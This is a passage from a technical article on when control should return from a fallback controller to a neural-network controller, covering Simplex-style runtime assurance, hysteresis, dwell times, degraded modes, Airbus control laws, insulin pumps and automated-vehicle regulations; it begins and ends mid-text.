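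Hysteresis also requires a fallback controller that can move the rover to where the return condition holds. A controller that could only brake would leave the rover about 0.2 m from the obstacle, where the condition would never hold. The fallback controller therefore stops the rover, picks a random safe direction, turns and drives away until the shortest reading reaches 0.81 m. In a corridor less than about 1.8 m wide, however, the rover could not have 0.81 m free on both sides, so a network that lost control there would not regain it before the end of the corridor.

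### Retraining the network while the fallback controller drives

Even with a generous margin, the network can make the same mistake at the next bollard. Under a low sun, a rover with an unchanged network could approach the bollard, lose control to the fallback controller, back away, return control to the network and approach again for as long as the shadow lasted. Designers can count the returns and latch the rover after a few in quick succession. The Neural Simplex Architecture is instead designed to remove the cause by retraining the network while the fallback controller is driving.

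In that period the network runs in *shadow mode*, which means that it receives the current state and computes an action, but the action does not reach the wheels. A separate adaptation module uses these actions for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program adjusts a network to earn higher rewards. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the action that the network proposes and adds a little random noise, so that the training covers a wider range of actions.
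2. It simulates one time step to find out where that action would have taken the rover.
3. It assigns a reward. In the rover example this is −20,000 if the action would have triggered the leaving condition and +10,000 if it would have reached the target. Any other action loses points in proportion to the remaining distance.
4. It adds the result to a pool of training examples and updates the network's weights.

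Phan and colleagues started the pool with a million examples from the original training, gradually replaced them with new ones, and found that this made the retraining more stable. They also collected examples while the network was driving, but changed its weights only while the fallback controller was in control.

An alternative is to replace each bad action with a safe one and train the network on the replacement. Phan and colleagues compared this with penalizing bad actions in simulations of a cart balancing a pole, using two learning algorithms and a million training steps for each. They then ran every trained network from the same 1,000 starting positions. With either algorithm, the networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, while those trained with penalties never did. This is probably because a network trained only on safe replacements gets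 no information about how bad its own choices were.

For the rover, Phan and colleagues ran the whole system from 10,000 random starting positions among 12 fixed obstacles. The fallback controller had to take over in 456 of these runs, and it drove for 70,974 steps in total, each of which produced one update to the network. To measure the effect, they tested the network alone, without its protection, from 1,000 starting positions:

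| Result per 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered the leaving condition | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Average total reward per run | −9,137 | −9,969 | −5,315 | −684 |

Continuing the original training instead helped much less. After another 71,000 updates, 108 runs still triggered the leaving condition, and the number that reached the target fell to 668. Even after three million more updates, these figures improved only to 78 and 879. Retraining during operation probably works better because it concentrates on states close to the switching boundary, whereas ordinary training starts from random positions.

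After 20,000 updates, however, the network's average reward was lower than before and more of its runs ran out of time, even though it triggered the leaving condition less often. Because control returns when the rover has enough room, not when retraining is complete, a partly retrained network like this would regularly be driving. The monitor would keep it safe, but it might do its job worse than the network it replaced.

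The second example is an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback controller can only turn the pump off, because insulin can't be removed once the patient has received it. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network and ran the system on 10,000 simulated episodes. The fallback controller took over in 250 of the first 400 episodes and in none of the rest. In a separate test from 1,000 starting states, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did. No failures in 1,000 independent runs is still consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate of about 3 in 1,000. The improvement was large partly because the starting network was so poor, and the patient was simulated with a set of linear equations.

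Both examples date from 2019 and use small networks that take a short list of numbers as input. Retraining a network that steers from camera images would be harder, because step 2 would require a simulator that produces the next image. Advocates of revalidation would also keep the retrained network out of use until it had passed its tests.

### Return tests that hold whatever the network does

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, had already published a return test that requires no knowledge of the network. SOTER is a programming framework for robots, and its main example is a drone that patrols a city. The programmer specifies a set of safe states, a smaller set of "safer" states inside it, and the interval Δ at which the decision module runs. The system has to meet three requirements:

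- Starting from any safe state, the fallback controller keeps the drone in the safe set indefinitely.
- Starting from any safe state, the fallback controller brings the drone into the safer set within a finite time and keeps it there for at least Δ.
- Starting from any safer state, no sequence of actions at all can take the drone out of the safe set within 2Δ.

Control returns to the network when the drone is in the safer set. The fallback controller takes over when some sequence of actions could take the drone out of the safe set within 2Δ. The factor of two gives the fallback controller time to act at least once before the drone can leave the safe set. Δ is 150 milliseconds in this example, so the decision module looks 0.3 seconds ahead.

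Desai and colleagues prove that a drone that meets these requirements and starts in a suitable state never leaves the safe set. The second requirement guarantees that the fallback controller will eventually hand control back, and the proof does not use it. The rover in the narrow corridor fails this second requirement.

Phan and colleagues object that SOTER's test is more conservative than necessary because it allows for actions that the network would never take. The criticism is fair if the alternative is to simulate the network itself, but their own rule for the rover also assumes the worst case, a dash at top speed towards the nearest obstacle. Worst-case tests have an advantage when the network steers from camera images. Simulating such a network requires generating the images that it would receive over the next second. If those images lack the hard shadow that caused the error, the simulated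 network will steer correctly, and the test will return control under the conditions in which the real network fails.

Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) extended the worst-case approach to groups of robots in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*. Each robot has its own fallback controller and decision module, and a function *h* measures how far the robot is from the edge of the recoverable region. If *λ* is the most that *h* could fall in one step, the fallback controller takes over from the network when *h* < *λ* and hands control back when *h* > *mλ*, where *m* is a whole number greater than one. The network then keeps control for at least *m* steps. They tested the design on flocks of robots, on rovers and on a small electricity grid. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) adapted SOTER to the Robot Operating System, a widely used software platform, so that engineers can protect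 a robot's components separately instead of wrapping the whole robot in one module.

### How long to wait before returning control

A return condition may be true only for a moment. A robot that swings from side to side across its path crosses the path twice in every full swing, so a test of position alone could return control in the middle of the oscillation. Switching repeatedly between two controllers can also make a machine unstable, even when each controller is stable by itself. Designers therefore often add a minimum *dwell time*, which is how long the fallback controller must stay in control before control can return to the network.

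Electricity grids have a similar rule. Under IEEE 1547, an American standard for connecting small generators to the grid, a solar inverter that has tripped may reconnect on its own, but only after the voltage and frequency have stayed within set ranges for a set time. The rule works well because the disturbance is in the grid, which the inverter can measure directly while disconnected.

A rover's distance sensors do not measure the condition of its network in this way, but shadow mode offers a partial equivalent. The decision module could require the network's proposed actions to remain acceptable for, say, ten seconds while the fallback controller drives. Phan and colleagues mention an earlier paper on drones that briefly suggested waiting until the complex controller's outputs had stabilised. The ten-second test would catch a network that was still misreading the current scene, but it could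 not show how the network would respond to the next one.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, calculated a dwell time for a real type of delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its planned path on a pavement 2 m wide. They simulated the fallback controller from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each and recorded how long the robot took to settle within 0.1 m of the path. They set the dwell time to 12.45 seconds, the longest time recorded in the region where they allowed the network to drive.

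This caution slowed the robot on a test track with sharp corners and straights of 7.5 to 10 m. The fallback controller drives at no more than 0.5 m/s, so the robot covers about 6 m in 12.45 seconds and would spend most of a straight under that controller after each switch. The network alone averaged 0.73 m/s on this track but strayed up to 1.375 m from the path. With Simplex, the robot stayed within 0.71 m of the path but averaged 0.492 m/s, practically the same as the fallback controller alone. On a gently curving track, where the network drove well, Simplex reduced the speed by almost nothing.

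The study also shows that a calculated region can be wrong. According to simulations on random paths, a robot under the fallback controller should have stayed within 0.681 m of its path. With a deliberately undertrained network, the Simplex robot strayed 0.936 m, because sharp corners produced situations that the random paths had not included. It stayed within the 1 m limit only because that limit was looser than the calculated one.

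In a follow-up, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduced this caution by using several fallback controllers instead of one. Engineers calculate beforehand which states each controller can recover the robot from, and under which conditions. During operation, the decision module combines these results into a region of recoverable states for the current conditions. It can also switch between fallback controllers to shorten the recovery. A larger region lets the network control the robot more of the time. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults.

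Nesti and colleagues tested hysteresis on physical hardware, a motor-driven arm that balances a free-swinging pendulum. Their monitor computes an instability index, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. Control passes from the network to a fallback controller when the index reaches 1, and returns to the network when the index falls below 0.1. Since the index grows with the square of the deviation, the network regains control once the deviation is about a third of its value at the edge. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, it began to lose balance under the network's control, the fallback controller steadied it, and the network resumed control.

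The researchers chose a mixed policy for their second machine, a rover with a laser scanner. The monitor limits the rover's speed near an obstacle and lifts the limit automatically once there is more room. If an obstacle enters the innermost zone, the rover stops, and the network cannot drive again until a person acknowledges the stop. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered such a stop within a tenth of a second. The design thus latches only for serious events, as some supporters of latching suggest.

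### Smooth transfer of control

A sudden change of controller can itself do harm. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, cite a pacemaker that jumps from 65 to 120 beats per minute when it switches controllers, which can make the patient dizzy. In a car, passengers would feel a sudden switch as a jerk.

They solve this by mixing the two controllers' commands. If *w* is the network's weight, the machine receives *w* times the network's command plus (1 − *w*) times the fallback controller's command. Ordinary Simplex allows only *w* = 1 or *w* = 0, but here a learning program adjusts *w* in small steps. A small remote-controlled car left its track 60 per cent fewer times with this method than with the network alone.

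However, the average of two safe commands may be unsafe. If the network steers to the left of a bollard and the fallback controller steers to the right, an equal mixture sends the machine straight into it. Jäger and colleagues (2026) point out that conflicting commands can cancel each other or hold the machine in a state that neither command was meant to produce, which makes a mixture hard to verify. Ramakrishna and colleagues restrict their method to systems that can tolerate some violations of their limits, such as a toy car that may cross a line.

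Blending the two controllers' commands is easier to justify when control returns to the network than when it leaves. In an emergency, the fallback controller must have full authority at once. When control returns, the rover is well inside the recoverable region, so the change can safely take a second or two. During that time, the monitor can check the blended command just as it would check the network's own.

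### When the fallback controller cannot cope

All these designs rely on a fallback controller that can recover the machine from any state in which it takes over. Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested a weaker fallback controller in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. They simulated cars that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and arrive before their fuel ran out, and injected faults into the planner's commands. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects any command that would make the trip unsafe or impossible to complete. A simple controller then slows the car and keeps it in its lane until the planner proposes an acceptable command.

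The share of successful trips rose from 44 per cent without protection to 73 per cent. An ordinary Simplex monitor, which checked only for immediate driving dangers, left it at 44 per cent. The prediction horizon also had to be long enough. With a horizon of one step, the fallback controller took over about 17 times per trip and only 52 per cent of trips succeeded. With four steps, it took over about 5 times and 72 per cent succeeded. In this design the planner regains control as soon as one of its commands passes the check, without hysteresis, so a short horizon lets the car drift towards trouble over many brief interventions.

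Tsai and Hariri then analysed 30 failed trips. The fallback controller had taken over in all of them but could not prevent the failure. In 24 cases the car violated a driving-safety limit, and 21 happened in dense traffic. Detection was late or absent in only nine. A better return condition would have helped little in most of these cases, because the car never got back to a state from which a return made sense. The fallback controller was a cautious driving routine without a proof of safety, so the failures do not refute Simplex. They do show how much the approach depends on the fallback controller, which is much harder to build for a busy road than to specify.

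### When the estimate of the machine's state is wrong

The main objection to automatic return is that every one of these tests depends on an estimate of where the machine is and what surrounds it. Desai and colleagues assume that the estimate is accurate within known bounds, and Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state. If the estimate is wrong, the same error can affect both the condition for leaving normal operation and the condition for returning to it. For example, a laser scanner's beam may pass through a glass door and register two metres of free space. The monitor then lets the network drive the rover at the door, and if something else has stopped the rover, the return test immediately gives control back to the network.

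A proof of safety does not protect against this. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that reasoning can be formally correct about a wrong model of the world, for example one that omits a pedestrian. A person at a screen might notice the door, which is a point in favour of manual release.

A partial reply is that designers can allow for errors of known size. If the rover's distance readings may be wrong by up to 0.1 m, adding 0.1 m to both thresholds preserves the guarantee. The network then loses control at 0.51 m and regains it at 0.91 m. This margin does not help with the glass door, where the error has no useful bound.

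The best available answer to such errors is to base the monitor on different sensors and methods from the network's. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that plain duplication offers little protection, because copies of a learned component share its design faults, whereas different algorithms or sensors have fewer failures in common. It applies this principle to perception as well as control. Nesti and colleagues' rover partly follows the same principle. Its monitor uses only the laser scanner, not the camera, and runs in an isolated part of the computer, so neither low sun nor an attack on the network's software can easily mislead it. But the network steers by the same laser distances, so a fault in the scanner would affect both.

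Zheng and colleagues propose that perception software should pass on its uncertainty, the source of each piece of information and any disagreement between sensors, and should report "unknown" when it cannot determine the answer. An automatic return test can use these reports well because refusing to return control usually only causes delay if the rover is safe where it is. A cautious designer could let either of two sensors remove control from the network but require both to agree before returning it. An ultrasonic sensor detects glass, so it would keep the rover from setting off towards the door even if the laser scanner reported a clear path. The test would still wrongly return control if both sensors missed a thin wire.

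## The view that the system should keep working with reduced capability

A latch, or a fallback controller that brakes, is useful only if the machine can stop safely. An aircraft at cruising altitude cannot, and a patient with type 1 diabetes still needs insulin when the pump has lost its glucose sensor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey and framework for robots that act on learned models, gives the further examples of robots that are balancing, supporting a person or holding a hazardous object. Such a robot may do harm if it stops at once, and may first have to steady itself, put down its load or hand over to a person. Since these machines have no harmless off state, their designers have to decide beforehand what each will keep doing when part of it fails.

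Engineers who favour degraded operation also apply the argument to machines that can stop. A needless stop leads to a restart, which has its own hazards, and a stationary vehicle can be an obstacle, as robotaxis stopped in traffic have been. But a rover that keeps moving slowly still needs working perception and steering, while a parked one needs only its brakes, so the case for continuing depends on how well the designers know what still works.

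People who hold this view also have to decide whether the degraded mode is only a step towards stopping or a state in which the system may remain. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) equates it with "emergency operation", ISO 26262's term for what a system does between reacting to a fault and reaching a safe state. But the standard also allows degraded operation to be a safe state in itself. A damaged car could then finish the day's work instead of driving only as far as the next lay-by.

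### Specifying a degraded mode

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for an explicit capability boundary for the degraded mode, so that nobody treats that mode as normal operation with somewhat worse performance. A monitor must be able to check the boundary, so a speed limit qualifies but "drive carefully" does not.

Suppose that a car has approval for city streets at up to 60 km/h, by day and night and in rain. It drives on the right and has cameras, radar and a laser scanner on the roof. The scanner fails. Tests have shown that the cameras and radar together reliably detect a pedestrian 25 m ahead in dry daylight. (All the figures for this car are illustrative.) If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s², stopping from a speed of *v* metres per second takes

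0.5*v* + *v*²/8 metres.

The car needs 43 m to stop from 60 km/h, so it can no longer drive at its normal speed. If the designers want it to stop 5 m short of the pedestrian, it has 20 m to do so. That allows about 39 km/h, so they set the limit at 35 km/h.

| Item | Specification after the roof scanner fails |
|---|---|
| Trigger | No valid scan for 0.3 seconds |
| Remaining functions | Keeping in lane, following traffic, obeying signals, pulling over to the right |
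| Functions withdrawn | Lane changes to the left, turns across oncoming traffic |
| Limits | 35 km/h, daylight, dry road |
| Monitor that still works | Radar, which checks the distances that the camera network estimates |
| Maximum duration | Ten minutes, or until the next suitable parking place if that comes sooner |
| Next step if things worsen | Pull over at once if rain starts, another sensor fails or the radar and cameras disagree; stop in lane only if the car cannot reach the roadside |
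| Return condition | The car is parked, the scanner has agreed with the radar for 60 seconds, and an operator has confirmed the result |

Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs about 1.7 seconds to slow from 60 to 35 km/h and travels about 23 m in that time. The scanner had covered that stretch of road before it failed, but somebody may have stepped into it since.

The row for the monitor is easy to overlook. In normal operation, the scanner both helped the network detect objects and provided an independent check on the cameras. Without it, the car may still drive well but have lost most of its protection against camera errors. Radar is only a partial substitute because it often has trouble picking out stationary objects.

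If the network learned to drive with data from all three kinds of sensor, an empty scanner channel is an unfamiliar input, and the network's output may get worse in ways the stopping-distance calculation doesn't cover. Engineers have to train it on examples with the scanner data missing, or switch to a second network that never used the scanner. They have to test either arrangement as thoroughly as the normal one.

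For each monitored condition, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks designers to write down the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it arrives, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to declare the event over. It also recommends watching for slow decline. A robot that keeps replanning, or whose safety filter intervenes increasingly often, may be running out of safety margin even though no single event counts as a failure.

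### Deciding which functions can stay

Designers can derive the list of remaining functions systematically instead of relying on intuition. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) describes a method for designing driverless cars that starts from what the car must do after each fault. There are three possible policies: carry on as normal, drive in a degraded mode, or only perform a stop. The policy determines which capabilities the car still needs and what fraction *Θ* of normal performance each must retain.

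Each sensor *e* contributes an amount *q*ₑ, between 0 and 1, to a capability such as detecting objects. The method combines the contributions as

1 − ∏(1 − *q*ₑ),

so that every further sensor adds less than the one before. Ferreira and Fallahi stress that this is an engineering rule of thumb and not a probability, since sensors can fail together. If a capability also needs computing, power or brakes, the weakest of these sets its level.

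Suppose that in the example car the scanner contributes 0.7 to seeing ahead, the cameras 0.6 and the radar 0.5. Together they give 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.94. Losing the scanner reduces this to 0.80, or 85 per cent of normal, which passes if *Θ* is 0.8. The method then repeats the test for each direction around the car. On the left, where this car has no radar, losing the scanner reduces the total from 0.88 to 0.60, or 68 per cent of normal, which fails. The car can keep following its lane but must not move to the left, although that move would have passed a test based on one overall score for "object detection".

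Ferreira and Fallahi tried the method only on an invented vehicle with invented parameters, so there is no evidence yet that it picks the right functions for a real one. More generally, a car that has to keep driving after a fault may need different hardware from one that only has to stop, and a manufacturer that wants a useful degraded mode has to pay for it before the first car leaves the factory.

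### Restricting the operating domain at run time

Listing a separate mode for every combination of failures soon becomes impractical. A car with 20 sensors has 20 possible single failures and 190 possible pairs. Colwell and colleagues (2018) proposed a more economical scheme in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, and built it into their own automated vehicle. In this scheme the vehicle carries its operating domain as data and narrows it during the journey. In outline, it works like this:

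1. Monitors report which capabilities the vehicle has lost.
2. The software removes the parts of the operating domain that depend on them. Without the scanner, for example, night driving and roads faster than 35 km/h drop out.
3. It compares the vehicle's surroundings and planned route with what is left.
4. If the vehicle is still inside the restricted domain, it continues on a route that stays inside. If it is outside, it has to get back in or stop.

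The same failure can lead a car to slow down and carry on along a quiet street by day, but to pull over on a fast road at night. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) mention a related proposal by Koopman, Osyk and Weast to add small domains for rare conditions, such as one for driving more slowly in freezing weather.

Run-time restriction suits learned components because it can be used even when no part has broken. The rover's own software could apply the ban on west-facing pavements late in the afternoon and leave the rest of the city open. A company can do the same for a whole fleet by hand, as Waymo did when it withdrew its robotaxis from freeways. But restriction requires somebody to know which conditions to exclude. After a steering error that nobody can explain, there is no obvious part of the domain to remove, and a lower speed limit only gives the fallback controller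 more time.

### Aircraft control laws

Airliners have had explicit degraded modes for decades, although their flight-control software contains no learned component. On an Airbus with electronic controls, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces according to rules that Airbus calls *control laws*.

| Law | Effect of moving the stick | Protection |
|---|---|---|
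| Normal | Requests a manoeuvre, and the computers work out how to move the surfaces | The computers keep the aircraft from stalling and limit its pitch, bank and speed |
| Alternate | Similar to normal law in pitch | Some protections are weaker or missing, and the aircraft can stall |
| Direct | Moves the surfaces in proportion to the stick | Warnings only |

The computers switch to a lower law automatically when they lose the sensors or equipment that the higher one needs. Crews can restore normal law after some faults by resetting a computer, but after others the aircraft stays in the lower law until it lands.

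The final report on Air France flight 447 (2012) by the French accident investigation bureau, BEA, documents a case of the latter. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed on an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the controls changed from normal to alternate law. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recovered. The readings were wrong for about a minute at most, but the aircraft remained in alternate law until it hit the sea, a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

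Returning quickly to normal law after such a fault can be dangerous, because ice can block several probes in the same way. Their readings may then agree but be wrong, and a protection that relies on a false speed could push the nose down when it should not. However, staying out of normal law meant that stall protection remained off after the readings had recovered. It is uncertain whether normal law would have saved the aircraft, since the crew would still have had to understand what was happening.

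Relying on the crew to restore normal operation can also fail. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the loss of an AirAsia Airbus A320 with 162 people on board in December 2014. A cracked solder joint had caused repeated warnings about the unit that limits rudder movement. Flight recorder data indicated that somebody then cut and restored the power to two flight computers, which disconnected the autopilot and put the controls into alternate law. To bring the computers back, the crew also had to switch each one off and on with its own button. They did not, and the aircraft stalled in alternate law. A separate reset works well on a stopped press, where the worker has time to think, but a crew struggling to control an aircraft may not have the attention for it.

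### Insulin pumps

An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor under the skin and adjusts its dose every few minutes. IEC 60601-1-10, the standard for medical devices that automatically regulate a patient's physiology, requires a *fallback mode* for when the device can no longer do this properly. Turning the pump off, as the simulated artificial pancreas did, guards against an overdose. But a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for several hours can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, so a real pump has to keep delivering some insulin.

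Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump, which US regulators approved in 2016, reduces its automation in two stages, according to its user guide. The pump leaves automatic dosing if it receives no sensor readings, or if it has been dosing at its upper limit for four hours or at its lower limit for two and a half. It then delivers a fixed background rate based on the patient's recent needs for up to 90 minutes. If the user deals with the problem in that time, usually by pricking a finger and entering the blood glucose reading, automatic dosing resumes. Otherwise the pump switches to manual mode and delivers the background rates that the user has programmed with a doctor. Prolonged high glucose also ends automatic dosing. To leave manual mode, the user needs a working, calibrated sensor and a new finger-prick reading.

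The pump's limits on dosing time are useful because they apply even when no fault has been detected. A program that has given the maximum dose for four hours may be responding to a false sensor reading or a blocked tube, and either is a good reason to ask a person to check.

Garg, Weinzimer and colleagues (2017) measured how much time people spent in automatic mode during the main trial of the 670G, in which 124 people used the pump at home for three months. The median was 88.0 per cent for adults and 75.8 per cent for adolescents. Berget and colleagues (2020) followed 92 children and young adults in ordinary use. Their time in automatic mode fell from 65.5 per cent in the first month to 51.2 per cent in the sixth, so the mode meant for exceptions came to account for almost half of their treatment.

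Each finger-prick request was a reasonable safeguard, but together they gave users a reason to stay in manual mode. Better design can reduce this burden. Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues (2022) found that more than 4,000 users of the later MiniMed 780G spent over 90 per cent of their time in automatic mode. The users of the two pumps differed, so design may not explain the whole improvement.

### What the rules for automated vehicles require

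The rules for automated driving focus on the state in which degraded operation ends, called the *minimal risk condition*. The usual definition comes from J3016, a classification of driving automation by the engineering association SAE. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes it as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the automated system may bring the vehicle when a trip cannot or should not continue. Continued slow driving is therefore not a minimal risk condition, though it may be the way to reach one. At J3016's Level 3, the system can prompt a person to take over after a failure, while at Level 4 it must handle the failure without a person taking over.

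The definition doesn't specify how good the stopping place has to be. In an analysis of J3016, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguished the condition a system can attain, given its own limitations, from the one it should attain, given only the road and the rest of the vehicle. Driving software that can no longer steer around traffic may only be able to stop in its lane, while a fully working system in the same car could have reached the hard shoulder. J3016's wording fits the condition the system can attain, although people often use the term for the one it should attain. If any attainable stop is good enough, a manufacturer has little reason to pay for a degraded mode that can reach the shoulder.

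*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar et al., 2021) argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions matched to different degradations, so that a lightly damaged vehicle would have to reach a better one than a badly damaged vehicle would. China's new mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, partly reflects this idea. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, it requires a Level 3 system to be able to change lanes during its minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver fails to take over. The standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

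*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, allows degraded operation. Its definition of a control strategy includes "temporary performance restrictions", such as a lower maximum speed. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, an on-board or remote operator may also ask the stationary vehicle to move to a better place nearby "with the remaining performance", at no more than 6 km/h, but the automated system remains responsible for the driving. At that speed a vehicle covers 100 m in a minute, which is enough to clear a junction.

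Kröger and Brettin report that, under the same regulation, a vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause has gone. ISO 23793-1, the international standard for these manoeuvres, is stricter and always requires human interaction before operation resumes. Neither sets out what to do after a partial failure, such as the loss of one of two power supplies, which leaves the car driving normally but without a backup. In sessions with up to eight specialists, Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the nearly 30 causes they had listed for such stops. In many of the resulting scenarios, the vehicle returned temporarily to the road, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. An operator would have to authorise that journey with hardly any guidance from the rules.

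### UN Regulations 157 and 185

*UN Regulation No 157* (2021) has a much more definite rule for returning to normal operation. It comes from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules, and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads while a driver remains available. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights and slows the car to a standstill unless the driver intervenes, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². The system then switches off. The driver can reactivate it only after a new engine start or run cycle, and only by a deliberate action, once the system has passed a self-check and has no failure that affects safety.

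This rule combines a latch with a restart. It suits the case of an unresponsive driver, because someone who can restart the car and switch the system on is at least awake. It gives less assurance when the system itself was at fault, because the self-check can find a dead sensor but not a network that misreads road markings. Regulation 157 does not require the driver to find out why the manoeuvre happened.

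UN Regulation 185 will cover automated driving much more broadly, including cars, buses and lorries. UNECE's vehicle forum approved it in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, documented safety argument and monitoring of vehicles in use.

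The regulation specifies when a vehicle must reach a *mitigated risk condition*, but not how it should get there or where it should end up. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. It might be in its lane, on the shoulder, beyond the next motorway exit or in a parking space. These places differ greatly in risk, and reaching either of the last two could take several minutes of degraded driving.

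GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that SAE commented in April 2026 that manufacturers would not have to report a vehicle that reached the condition in an unsafe place, and that the regulation did not define an unsafe place. It also reports that a paper the United Kingdom submitted in September still listed the definition of the condition, the deactivation of driving features and the duties after a stop as open questions. The new regulation has therefore not settled when an automated vehicle may drive itself again.

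### Rare use, confusion and the temptation to carry on

Degraded modes get little use. Suppose a fleet drives a million hours a year, each car loses its scanner once in 10,000 hours, and the degraded mode lasts ten minutes. The fleet then spends only about 17 of those million hours in the degraded mode. A flaw that causes a collision once in a thousand hours of degraded driving could remain hidden for decades.

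Designers can compensate by creating the faults themselves. They can disconnect scanners on a test track, remove scanner data in simulation, or run the degraded software in shadow mode during ordinary trips and compare its decisions with those of the full system. A hundred cars in shadow mode collect 17 hours of data in about ten minutes. But designers cannot learn from shadow mode how other drivers react to a car doing 35 km/h where everyone else is doing 60, so they still need some testing on real roads.

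People also lose track of which mode a machine is in, or may know the mode's name without understanding what has changed. The recording from Air France 447 shows that one pilot read out the alternate-law message soon after it appeared, yet the crew did not act as though the aircraft could now stall. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a handover should tell the person what the system was doing, what hazard it detected, what it can no longer do and how much time remains. Negotiators from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with a European road-safety group, have proposed that automated cars handing over control should signal through more than one sense and gradually reduce their own steering and braking. Passengers in a driverless taxi do not drive, so the risk of confusion shifts to the remote operator, who may be looking after several vehicles in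 different modes.

Commercial pressure can delay the return to normal operation, unlike the pressure to bypass a latch, which hastens it. A slow car still earns fares and a repair costs money, so an operator may let the temporary mode become permanent. Airlines may fly with certain items out of order, but under the US system of minimum equipment lists most of these items have a repair deadline, commonly 3, 10 or 120 days. A car's software can enforce a ten-minute limit more reliably than an inspector can enforce a ten-day one, provided that clearing the alarm does not restart the clock. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also calls for a limit on automatic recovery attempts, and allows normal operation to resume only after the condition is resolved and an authorized person has renewed the system's permission to act.

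None of these measures repairs the network. If the rover completes its deliveries at half speed without a collision, the company may conclude that the problem was minor and run the same weights on the next sunny afternoon.

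## The view that the component must be restarted or corrected before it returns

A rover that steered toward the bollard still has the same network after it has driven home at half speed or stood all night until an operator released it. Some engineers would therefore keep the network from controlling the wheels until someone has restarted or corrected it. Restarting the computer takes a minute, while retraining and retesting the network can take a team months.

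A real change to the component gives people a reason to expect different behaviour next time, which they don't get from seeing that a monitor has stopped raising alarms. But the change has to affect the part of the system where the fault is, and people often have to choose a remedy before they have located the fault.

### Eight remedies, from cheap to costly

The times in this table are rough estimates for a single delivery rover.

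| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves untouched | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the input | One camera image, which the rover skips | Anything the program has inferred from earlier images | A tenth of a second |
| Clear running memory | Temporary results, such as the list of nearby objects | The program, its settings and the weights | Under a second |
| Restart the process | All the memory of the driving program, including stuck or leaked parts | The operating system, the drivers and every file on disk | Seconds |
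| Restart the machine | The operating system, the drivers and attached devices such as the camera | Every file on disk, including the weights and calibration | About a minute |
| Roll back the model | The weights and the software that belongs with them | The rover's surroundings and the older version's own flaws | Minutes to install, hours to check |
| Retrain the model | The weights | The sensors, the task and any gap in the data that nobody noticed | Days to months |
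| Narrow the task | The conditions in which the network may steer | The weights, and any errors within the remaining conditions | Minutes to impose, but deliveries suffer until somebody lifts it |
| Withdraw the component | What steers the rover | The customers' need for deliveries | Minutes to switch off, perhaps years to replace |

Narrowing the task comes late in the table because it reduces what the system can do, but an operator can make the change immediately. A company would often do this first, keeping its rovers off west-facing pavements while its engineers retrain the network.

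A full restart does not change the model's weights, but clearing the memory can still fix an error caused by data the program had accumulated. For instance, software that has mistaken a shadow for a moving object may keep predicting that object's path for several seconds.

### Microreboots and preventive restarts

Much of the evidence on restarts comes from internet services. In the early 2000s, researchers at Berkeley and Stanford developed *recovery-oriented computing*. They took it for granted that software would fail and concentrated on shortening the recovery. The share of time for which a service works is

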